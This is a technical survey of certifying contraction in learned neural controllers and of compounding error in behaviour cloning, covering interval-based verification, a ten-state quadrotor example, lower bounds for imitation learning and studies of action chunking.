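Let the plant follow dx/dt = f(x, u), where f is known and u is the control signal. With a controller u = π(x), the closed loop has a Jacobian J that combines the plant's own dynamics with its response to the controller. A tiny difference δ between two runs follows dδ/dt = Jδ. In a metric M(x), its squared length is δᵀMδ, which changes at the rate δᵀ(MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ)δ. The closed loop therefore contracts at rate c in a region if the matrix

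**MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM**

has no positive eigenvalue at any state there. The terms MJ + JᵀM measure how quickly the closed loop stretches or shrinks a difference at the current state. Ṁ is the rate at which the metric itself changes as the state moves, and 2cM sets how fast the shrinking has to be. If the eigenvalues of M lie between a and b, transient growth in ordinary length is at most a factor of √(b/a).

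*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) illustrates the use of a state-dependent metric with a small system that has no controller: dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = x₁² − x₂. Measured by Euclidean distance, some differences between nearby trajectories grow wherever |x₁| > 1, because a change in x₁ then has a strong effect on x₂. But x₁ and x₂ + x₁² both decay at rate 1, so distances measured in these two quantities always shrink. Expressing these distances in the original coordinates gives a metric that depends on x₁.

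The second network learns the metric by outputting a matrix Θ(x). Setting M = ΘᵀΘ + aI with a > 0 keeps M positive definite whatever the weights. Gradient descent then adjusts both networks to remove positive eigenvalues. The two networks depend on each other because a metric is only valid for a particular controller. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2025) notes that training on this inequality alone tends to converge poorly. An earlier method, C3M, therefore adds conditions that don't involve the controller and that require differences to shrink by themselves in the directions the controls can't push.

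### From sampled points to whole regions

C3M evaluates its conditions at sampled states and penalises violations. A loss of zero shows that the conditions hold at those states, but they may fail at other states.

One way to cover the gaps between grid points is to bound how fast the largest eigenvalue changes. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state in the region is within τ of a grid point, then a value of −Lτ or less at every grid point proves the inequality throughout the region. This requires a fine grid. Preciado used 64 million points with a small neural metric for the two-state system above, and certified 13 of 20 training runs. Simpler polynomial metrics would need about 250,000 points in two dimensions, 2.4 × 10¹¹ in four and 4 × 10¹⁷ in six, according to an extrapolation that assumes the ratio of the margin to L stays the same.

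Bound propagation covers a whole box of states in one calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a widely used verifier does this. The verifier breaks an expression into elementary steps and encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines. For example, if the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output is at least 0 and at most (x + 1)/2. Substituting these lines backwards from the output to the input gives a linear function that lies below the whole expression throughout the box. This function has its minimum at a corner of the box, so the minimum is easy to find. If it is too low to prove the required bound, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes, where the lines fit more closely.

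The same method can bound J and Ṁ, since the derivatives of a network are also sequences of elementary steps. The bounds are differentiable in the weights, so training can improve them directly instead of improving the values at sampled points. On a two-dimensional quadrotor, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### A rearrangement that loses less precision

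Bounds become loose when the same quantity appears several times. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of x as independent. Θ appears in every term of the contraction inequality, so its bounds loosen in the same way.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, reduce this loss by bounding a different matrix,

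G = Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI)) + a(J + cI).

The left side of the contraction inequality equals G + Gᵀ, so the inequality holds exactly when G + Gᵀ has no positive eigenvalue. G is the product of Θᵀ and the sum Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI), and writing it this way leaves fewer repeated terms.

Their scalar example has a = 0 and c = 0.5, with Θ between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1. The original form is

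2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2cΘ².

Interval arithmetic puts its three terms in the ranges [−2, 2], [−4, −1.5] and [0.25, 1]. These ranges add up to [−5.75, 1.5], so the test fails. The upper limit is unattainable because it uses Θ = 1 in the first and last terms and Θ = 0.5 in the middle one, while Θ must have the same value in all three.

The rearranged form is 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)). J + c lies in [−0.5, 1.5], and multiplying by Θ leaves that range unchanged. Adding Θ̇ gives [−2.5, 0], and multiplying by 2Θ gives [−5, 0], so the test now passes. In this example the new range is exact, because the expression reaches both endpoints at Θ = 1.

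### Checking 2ⁿ matrices instead of 2^(n²)

Bound propagation gives a separate range for each of the n² entries of G. The next step is to show that every matrix within those ranges satisfies the inequality. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is a convex function of the entries, so its maximum occurs where every entry is at one end of its range. With ten states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of endpoints to consider, more than 10³⁰.

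Harapanahalli and colleagues use a result from 1994 that reduces the number to 2ⁿ. Write C for the matrix of midpoints and R for the matrix of half-widths. For any vector v and any G within the ranges,

vᵀGv ≤ vᵀCv + |v|ᵀR|v|,

where |v| replaces each coordinate of v by its absolute value. Now let D be a diagonal matrix containing the signs of v, each +1 or −1. Then |v| = Dv, and the right side becomes vᵀ(C + DRD)v. The worst case therefore depends only on the pattern of signs, and n coordinates have 2ⁿ patterns. Each C + DRD also lies within the ranges, so the test is exact for the interval matrix and adds no looseness of its own. Ten states need 1,024 eigenvalue calculations, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. Half would suffice, because reversing every sign leaves DRD unchanged.

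### A quadrotor with ten states

Harapanahalli and colleagues applied the method to a simulated quadrotor whose state consists of three positions, three velocities, thrust, roll, pitch and yaw. The controller sets how fast the thrust and the three angles change. Training began with a region 1% of the final size in each dimension and enlarged it in steps whenever the loss reached zero, at which point the inequality was proved for the current region. The final region was:

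| Quantity | Certified range |
|---|---|
| Position, on each axis | −10 to 10 |
| Velocity, on each axis | −5 to 5 |
| Thrust per unit of mass | 2/3 to 4/3 of gravity |
| Roll and pitch | −22.5° to 22.5° |
| Yaw | −90° to 90° |

The certified rate is 0.1, so distances in the learned metric halve about every 7 units of time. The region was too large for a single set of bounds, so it was divided into a 10-by-10 grid of cells over roll and pitch. Each cell requires the 1,024 checks, for a total of 102,400. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds of compilation.

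The controller can also follow a planned flight. If x′ is the planned state and u′ the planned control signal, it applies

u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′.

When the state x equals the planned state x′, the controller outputs the planned input u′, so the plan is itself a trajectory of the closed loop and nearby trajectories converge to it. The added terms preserve contraction if the metric M doesn't change in the directions that the controls push. For this quadrotor, M may therefore depend on position and velocity but not on thrust or the angles. Some earlier controllers had to search during flight for the shortest path between x and x′ in the metric, whereas this one only evaluates the network twice.

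### Staying inside the region

The inequality holds inside the region, but there is no proof that the quadrotor stays there. In some of 100 simulated runs along a knot-shaped path, the quadrotor left the region before the controller brought it back, and the certificate doesn't cover those excursions.

As Preciado points out, the proof follows a curve of states between the two runs, so the whole curve, not just the two runs, must stay inside the region as the curve moves. This is the continuous-time version of the straight-line condition in the first section. A convex region that no run can leave satisfies this condition.

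For a planned flight, Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition. If the region contains every state within an ordinary distance r of the plan, the guarantee covers starting states within r√(a/b) of the plan. In the quadrotor example, a = 1 and b = 50. If the plan is to hover at the centre of the region, the nearest boundaries are the roll and pitch limits, 0.39 radians away. The guaranteed starting distance is therefore 0.39/√50, or about 0.056, measured over all ten coordinates together. The region includes positions up to 10 from the centre, but this condition doesn't guarantee recovery from a position error of 0.1. The actual metric may allow larger errors, since the calculation uses only the limits on its eigenvalues.

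A separate proof of invariance would remove the problem. The discrete-time contraction test that Li and colleagues describe first uses a Lyapunov function to verify that no trajectory can leave a given set, then checks pairs of nearby states within that set. The test compares the states directly, so it needs no derivatives, but the verifier has to search over both a state and its difference from a nearby state, which doubles the number of dimensions.

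### One eigenvalue calculation per cell

In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) uses a test that requires less computation. It bounds every entry of the original inequality's left side over a cell of the state space, then builds a single matrix with the upper bounds on the diagonal and the largest absolute values off the diagonal. If this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, the inequality holds throughout the cell.

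This test needs only one eigenvalue calculation, whatever the number of states, but it discards the signs of the off-diagonal entries. It can therefore reject a matrix that satisfies the inequality, even when every entry is known exactly. For example, the 3-by-3 matrix with −1 in every entry has eigenvalues −3, 0 and 0, so it satisfies the inequality. The test rejects it because making the off-diagonal entries positive gives an eigenvalue of 1. Smaller cells tighten the bounds on the entries, but the test still discards the signs.

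Davydov trained a controller and a metric for an inverted pendulum, starting with 256 cells and using more when training stalled. After 20,000 passes, the certified region included angles up to 160° either side of upright and angular velocities up to 5.33. The control signal stayed within a fixed limit, which the quadrotor method doesn't enforce. But the analysis used c = 0, so the certificate shows that distances never grow but gives no rate at which they shrink.

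A two-state system is easy to partition because halving a cell along every dimension produces only four smaller cells, whereas doing so in a ten-state system produces 1,024. The quadrotor method avoided much of this growth by dividing cells only along roll and pitch.

### Searching for counterexamples

Another approach alternates between training and verification. The learner fits a metric at sampled states, and the verifier tries to prove the inequality everywhere. States where the proof fails are added to the training data. Preciado studied this loop for systems without a controller.

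A valid metric can still fail verification. On a coarse grid of 121 × 121 points, 19 of 20 runs on the small system above stalled because the fixed training target was weaker than the margin required for verification. Raising the target to match that margin made the metrics vary more steeply, which increased the required margin further, and all 20 runs diverged. Refining the grid to 2,001 × 2,001 points allowed 19 of 20 runs to succeed with the matched target and all 20 with the fixed target.

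The counterexamples themselves showed no clear benefit. In a model of two connected generators, all 20 runs with them and all 20 without them succeeded on the smallest region, and none succeeded on two larger ones. With eight times the verification budget, the verifier later certified two of the rejected metrics for the middle region, so a failed proof doesn't show that a system fails to contract. The generator model is one of the few cases with a proved invariant region, because its energy never increases.

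Some of these problems didn't need a learned metric. For the small system, the constant metric that weights the square of x₁ by 12 and the square of x₂ by 1 proves contraction at the required rate of 0.4 for x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2. A constant metric also works for the generators in the smallest region. Preciado found both metrics by direct calculation after the training experiments. But the weight on x₁ must grow with the square of the region's width, and no constant metric works on the whole plane.

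### How wrong the model can be

All these proofs use the equations of the plant. Suppose the true system is dx/dt = f(x) + d(x), where d is the model's error. Let δ₀ be the largest size of d in the region and δ₁ the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian. If the largest eigenvalue in the contraction inequality is at most −η for the model, Preciado proves that the true system still contracts when

η > μδ₀ + 2bδ₁.

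Here μ measures how fast the metric varies between states, and b is the metric's largest eigenvalue. The first term arises because the error d changes the direction of motion and hence Ṁ. If the metric is constant, μ is zero, and contraction depends only on how the error varies between states, not on its size. For example, a constant force that the model omits moves the resting point but doesn't change how runs converge.

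In one test, the learner received a model fitted to simulated trajectories. The model matched its training targets to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but those targets were derivatives estimated from positions at discrete times. Over the whole region, the model's error could be as large as 0.0005, and the error's Jacobian nearly as large. Together they used up about 95% of the available margin, mostly because of the Jacobian. The certificate remained valid, but the training fit gave no indication of how close it came to failing. Preciado could calculate the true error only because the simulation's equations were known.

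### A learned metric as a reward

When the dynamics model is itself learned, a metric can still help train a controller even if it proves nothing about the real system. Cho and colleagues train a metric at sampled states using a learned model, then use it to reward a reinforcement learning policy for following a reference path. At each step the reward is

1/(1 + (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)),

where x′ is the reference state. The policy practises in a simulator, so errors in the learned model affect only the metric. A poor metric changes how the reward falls with distance, but the reward is still highest when the tracking error is zero.

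Simulations compared the method, CARL, with C3M and with the same kind of reinforcement learning using ordinary distance instead of M. The table shows total tracking error relative to the starting error, so lower is better. "Narrow data" means that the dynamics model was trained on 10,000 samples near reference paths instead of 100,000 spread across the state and control ranges.

| System (number of states) | CARL | C3M | Ordinary distance | CARL, narrow data | C3M, narrow data |
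|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (4) | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 10.8 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft (6) | 7.49 | 29.6 | 12.7 | 7.87 | 33.2 |
| Landing drone (6) | 2.47 | 2.63 | 2.64 | 2.53 | 3.88 |
| Quadrotor (10) | 5.55 | 6.97 | 5.84 | 5.75 | 5.96 |

Narrow data harmed C3M much more on the car, probably because C3M trains its controller directly on the learned model. The learned metric clearly improved on ordinary distance for the car and the aircraft, but the differences for the landing drone and the quadrotor were smaller than the uncertainty. CARL also tracked best on three real robots, including a six-legged one with 23 states, though each method had only five trials per robot.

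Cho and colleagues prove that the tracking error goes to zero if some controller contracts in the metric and the learned policy is exactly optimal. They don't verify either condition for the trained networks, so CARL has no certificate for any region of states. Other ways to learn a policy when the dynamics are unknown start from demonstrations.

### From physical states to latent states

In the certified examples, the state consists of two to ten physical quantities, and the controller receives their exact values. In practice, an observer would have to estimate some of them. The separation principle justifies using those estimates only if the controlled plant contracts everywhere, but these certificates hold only within a region of the state space.

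Latent states are usually much larger. With 64 dimensions, the corner test would need 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) checks per cell, which would take 585 years at a billion checks per second. Davydov's test would need only one calculation per cell, but the bounds on the 4,096 matrix entries would probably be too loose without a very fine partition.

Choosing the region to certify is also harder in a latent space. An engineer can say which speeds and angles a quadrotor should handle, but a box of latent values may include many vectors that no observation would produce, and the proof has to cover them too. If the controller acts on a world model, the transition function is known exactly because it is a network with fixed weights. But contraction of that model implies little about the physical system without bounds on the model's error and on how much the encoder and decoder distort distances.

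Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) don't require checking the corners because their contraction certificate is built into the update equation, but this method can't certify an arbitrary existing plant and controller.

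## Imitation learning in stable systems

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert. The policy learns to predict the expert's action from the state, using data recorded while the expert controlled the plant. The copy is never exact, and a slightly wrong action takes the plant to a slightly different state from the one the expert would have reached. The policy chooses its next action from there, and the plant may drift further from the states in the data. Researchers call this compounding error.

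A policy and a plant together form a recurrent system, in which errors can grow even if the plant is stable. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a policy with a small training error can fail by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps, H, even when the plant is contracting both by itself and under the expert's control.

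### When the learned loop is stable

Suppose first that the learned policy π̂ and the true plant together satisfy an exponential form of δISS. If two runs start from the same state and their actions at step k differ by an added disturbance of size dₖ, their states after step t differ by at most

K(dₜ + Ldₜ₋₁ + L²dₜ₋₂ + …), with L < 1.

The expert's run is also a run of this loop with a disturbance added at each state the expert visits, equal to the expert's action minus the policy's action. The sizes of these disturbances are the errors that training measures. We write E for the sum of these errors over the run.

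Each dₖ adds at most K(1 + L + L² + …)dₖ to the later distances, so the distances between the policy's states and the expert's add up to at most KE/(1 − L). If the policy has Lipschitz constant ℓ, the actions differ by at most ℓ times these distances plus E. For a cost that changes by at most 1 per unit of change in state or action, the policy's total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most

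K(2 + ℓ)E/(1 − L).

This is the positive lemma of Simchowitz and colleagues. With K = 1, L = 0.9 and ℓ = 1, the factor in front of E is 30, regardless of the run's length.

The lemma requires the learned loop to be stable. If we know only that the expert's loop is stable, the bound depends instead on the policy's mistakes at the states the policy itself visits, as with world models. The data contain no expert actions at those states.

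### Two plants that look the same in the data

The core of the lower bound is a pair of linear plants. The state has two coordinates, p and q, and the action has two parts, u and v. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the plants and their experts are:

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.9p + 0.6q + u |
| Next q | −0.6p + 0.2q + v | 0.2q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
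| Expert's v | 0.6p | 0 |

Without control, both plants settle at zero, with spectral radii of 0.8 and 0.9. Each plant's own expert sets p to zero in one step and shrinks q to a fifth of its value. But if the experts are swapped, p grows by a factor of 2.3 at every step.

Suppose all the demonstrations start with p = 0. In both plants, p stays at zero, the expert applies u = −0.6q and v = 0, and q shrinks to a fifth of its value. The recordings are identical, so a learner can't tell from them which plant produced them or how its expert would respond to an error in p.

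Near zero, a smooth policy that matches these data must have the form u = mp − 0.6q for some number m. Each step then multiplies an error in p by 1.4 + m in plant 1 and by m − 0.9 in plant 2. These factors differ by 2.3, so for any m the learner chooses, at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. If the policy ignores p (m = 0), the factor in plant 1 is 1.4. Plant 1 is stable by itself only because p and q act on each other, and the copied action −0.6q cancels q's effect on p. The connected loop is therefore unstable even though its parts are stable, as in the earlier example of the lagging sensor.

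Doing nothing at all would keep both plants stable, but it would not imitate the expert, who plays u = −0.6q.

The remaining step is to introduce a small error in p. Half of the demonstrations start in a separate region, where the expert uses a nonlinear function of the state to reach zero in one step. The learner must estimate this function from a finite number of examples, so its policy misses zero by a small distance ε in the p direction. This error is counted only once in the training error, but during execution it grows by at least 15% per step in one of the plants. An initial error of 0.001 therefore exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

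The argument depends on the learner not having the plant's equations. With those equations, the search could be limited to policies that stabilise the plant, as with the certified controllers in the previous section.

### Three lower bounds

The full proofs join the two regions smoothly and extend the argument to nonlinear policies. In all three results the expert is smooth and deterministic, its loop with the plant is stable, and some learning method achieves a training error of order ε. Leaving out constants, the execution error in the worst case is at least:

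| Learned policy | Plant without control | Execution error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stable | 1.05ᴴε, up to a fixed ceiling |
| Smooth on average, with more general noise | Stable | 1.05ᴴε, up to a ceiling of εʳ with r < 1 |
| Any | May be unstable | 2ᴴε, up to a fixed ceiling |

A policy is simple if it uses only the current state, its average action has limited slope and curvature, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. Examples include smooth deterministic networks and policies with fixed Gaussian noise. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 after 50 steps, 132 after 100 and 17,000 after 200. Relaxing the limits on slope and curvature lowers the ceiling. The bound applies however the learner finds its policy, including by reinforcement learning on the recorded data with a known cost, as long as it can't interact with the plant or ask the expert for more data.

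The second result also covers noise that varies with the state, provided the noise is sufficiently spread out. It is weaker because its upper bound on the error is looser. If r were 0.8, for example, a training error of 0.00001 would only be guaranteed to stay on the order of 0.0001 or below. Large errors are also rare in this case, and the result measures error in a way that gives them extra weight.

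The third result places no restriction on the policy, which may be random, discontinuous or based on the whole history. It does require the number of state dimensions to grow with the logarithm of H, and for 50 steps it requires 37 dimensions.

These are worst-case results. For every learning method there is some plant and expert in the family on which it fails, but the theorems don't show how common such plants are in practice.

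### Policies that escape the first bound

To show how more complex policies can help, Simchowitz and colleagues use a plant with one number and an unknown sign. Take x → ±1.1x + u. The action u = −1.1x or u = 1.1x sends x to zero if it matches the sign and multiplies it by 2.2 in size if it doesn't. A smooth deterministic policy makes errors grow by at least 10% a step for one of the signs. Dropping any one of the restrictions on simple policies avoids this:

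- A policy that alternates between the two actions over time reaches zero within two steps.
- A policy that picks one of them at random has removed the error after ten steps with probability 1,023/1,024. Otherwise the error is about 2,660 times its original size.
- A policy that switches between them according to the size of x, with ever narrower bands near zero, lets the error grow at most 4.84-fold before removing it. It is deterministic but not smooth.

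The construction used to prove the first bound fails against similar policies. Because these policies are tailored to that construction, they show the theorem's limits but do not show how to train a robot.

In simulations of the full construction, ordinary behaviour cloning performed worse when executed as training continued, even though its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because they don't destabilise the plant. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better than ordinary cloning. They improved further when they executed four or eight actions at a time without new state measurements in between.

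Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, bound the execution error of policies whose action distributions at nearby states overlap almost completely. If the plant is exponentially stable around the expert's runs, so that the effect of a changed action fades without correction, the error is at most on the order of H times the total training error. Deterministic policies almost never meet the overlap condition, because they usually map nearby states to different actions.

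Policies with Gaussian noise qualify, but this doesn't contradict the first lower bound. When the expert is deterministic, noise of size σ adds roughly σ to the training error at every step, and the constant in the bound grows like 1/σ, so reducing the noise doesn't make the bound small.

### Demonstrations that include recovery

More varied data remove the ambiguity directly. In the two-plant example, the expert at p = 0.1 and q = 0 plays u = −0.14 in plant 1 and u = 0.09 in plant 2, so data that include this state distinguish the two plants.

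Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning suffices if the expert's states have a smooth enough probability density and few of those states lie near the edge of the region the density covers. The execution error is then at most proportional to H times the training error, plus a term for the states near the edge. The closed loop under the expert must be stable, but the plant by itself need not be. The theorem also requires smooth policies and a training error that is already small.

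An expert who does the task well may never visit such a broad range of states. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, therefore add noise to the expert's actions before the plant receives them. They record the actions the expert intended, so the data include how the expert recovers from each disturbance. When half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the total squared execution error is at most a constant times H/σ² times the squared training error, where σ is the size of the noise.

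This holds even for plants that are unstable without control, if the plant, expert and learned policy are smooth and σ is below a limit that depends on their smoothness. It is consistent with the third lower bound, which concerns demonstrations without added noise.

The noise doesn't have to move the state in every direction, because it enters the plant through the actions, just as the policy's mistakes do. It therefore moves the state most in the directions where mistakes grow fastest. The clean demonstrations matter because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system. Zhang and colleagues give a case in which noisy data alone leave an error of order σ⁴, although a single clean demonstration would identify the right policy.

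On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this method needed only one round of data collection to perform about as well as DAgger, which repeatedly queries the expert for actions in states the learned policy has reached. Policies trained on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones performed very poorly.

### Executing several actions without feedback

If the plant is stable by itself, changing how the policy acts can be enough. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions from one state, and the robot executes them before observing the state again.

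Suppose the plant is x → −0.9x + u, but the learner has fitted the model x → 0.9x + u and the policy u = −0.5x. In the model, this policy shrinks x to 0.4x at every step. In the real plant, it turns x into −1.4x, so errors grow by 40% a step. Now let the policy plan a chunk by simulating itself in the wrong model, which gives the actions −0.5x, −0.2x, −0.08x and so on. The real state at the end of each chunk is then:

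| Actions per chunk | Size of the error after one chunk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.60 |

The planned actions decay because the simulated loop is stable, and the plant then contracts before the next wrong reaction. The error still grows by 40% at the first step of each chunk, but when chunks have four or more actions, it shrinks from one chunk to the next.

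Zhang and colleagues prove this in general. If the plant contracts at rate L and the learned policy is stable in some model, even one that doesn't resemble the plant, the real loop is stable once the chunk is longer than a logarithm of the system's constants divided by log(1/L). The total squared execution error is then at most a constant times the squared training error, and the constant doesn't depend on H. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action gives no such guarantee.

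Their experiments are consistent with this. On a difficult simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success, and the number of actions executed mattered more than the number predicted. The arm's low-level controller moves it to commanded positions, so the policy acts on a stable system. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking made its performance much worse.

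### Whether stability explains the benefit on robots

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, doubt that executing actions without feedback is essential. They compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation. These are the success rates on three sets of simulated tasks:

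| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

They also prove that, in smooth deterministic systems without a contraction assumption, a delay of k steps and chunks of k actions give the same upper bound on compounding error, (k + 1)^(H/k) instead of 2ᴴ. Older observations help because the robot had drifted less when it made them.

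Another reason is that human demonstrators pause, for instance after gripping a handle, and a policy given only the current state can't determine how long the pause has lasted. Pauses can't explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose expert was a deterministic policy acting on the full state. Random delays worked better than fixed ones on Tool Hang, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to averaging, since the policy draws on many learned relationships between observations and actions. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) likewise finds that randomly delayed policies do well, though not as well as chunks, and suggests that compounding errors may not be the whole explanation.

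In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested the premise of the chunking theorem on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each recorded state, Goyal changed one action slightly, replayed the rest unchanged and fitted an exponential rate to the distance from the original run. Over 24 steps, the fitted rate implied that the distance at least halved in only 0% to 5.5% of demonstration states, depending on the task, and at least doubled in 3% to 31%. The rest showed no clear change of that size. Over eight steps, between 40% and 85% of states counted as expanding, because the distance grows mostly right after the changed action and then levels off.

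Early growth is compatible with contraction because the constant K allows it. The lack of later decay is harder to reconcile with the theorem. States without a clear trend could still contract by up to 2.8% a step, but at L = 0.97 the required chunk length is 33 times the logarithm in the formula. That length exceeds the 8 to 24 actions per chunk in Goyal's tests unless the logarithm is below 1.

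Letting the policy replan after every step often stopped the error from clearly growing, but rarely made it shrink. The task-specific policies had learned from demonstrations without added disturbances, and Goyal suggests training policies explicitly to recover from disturbances.
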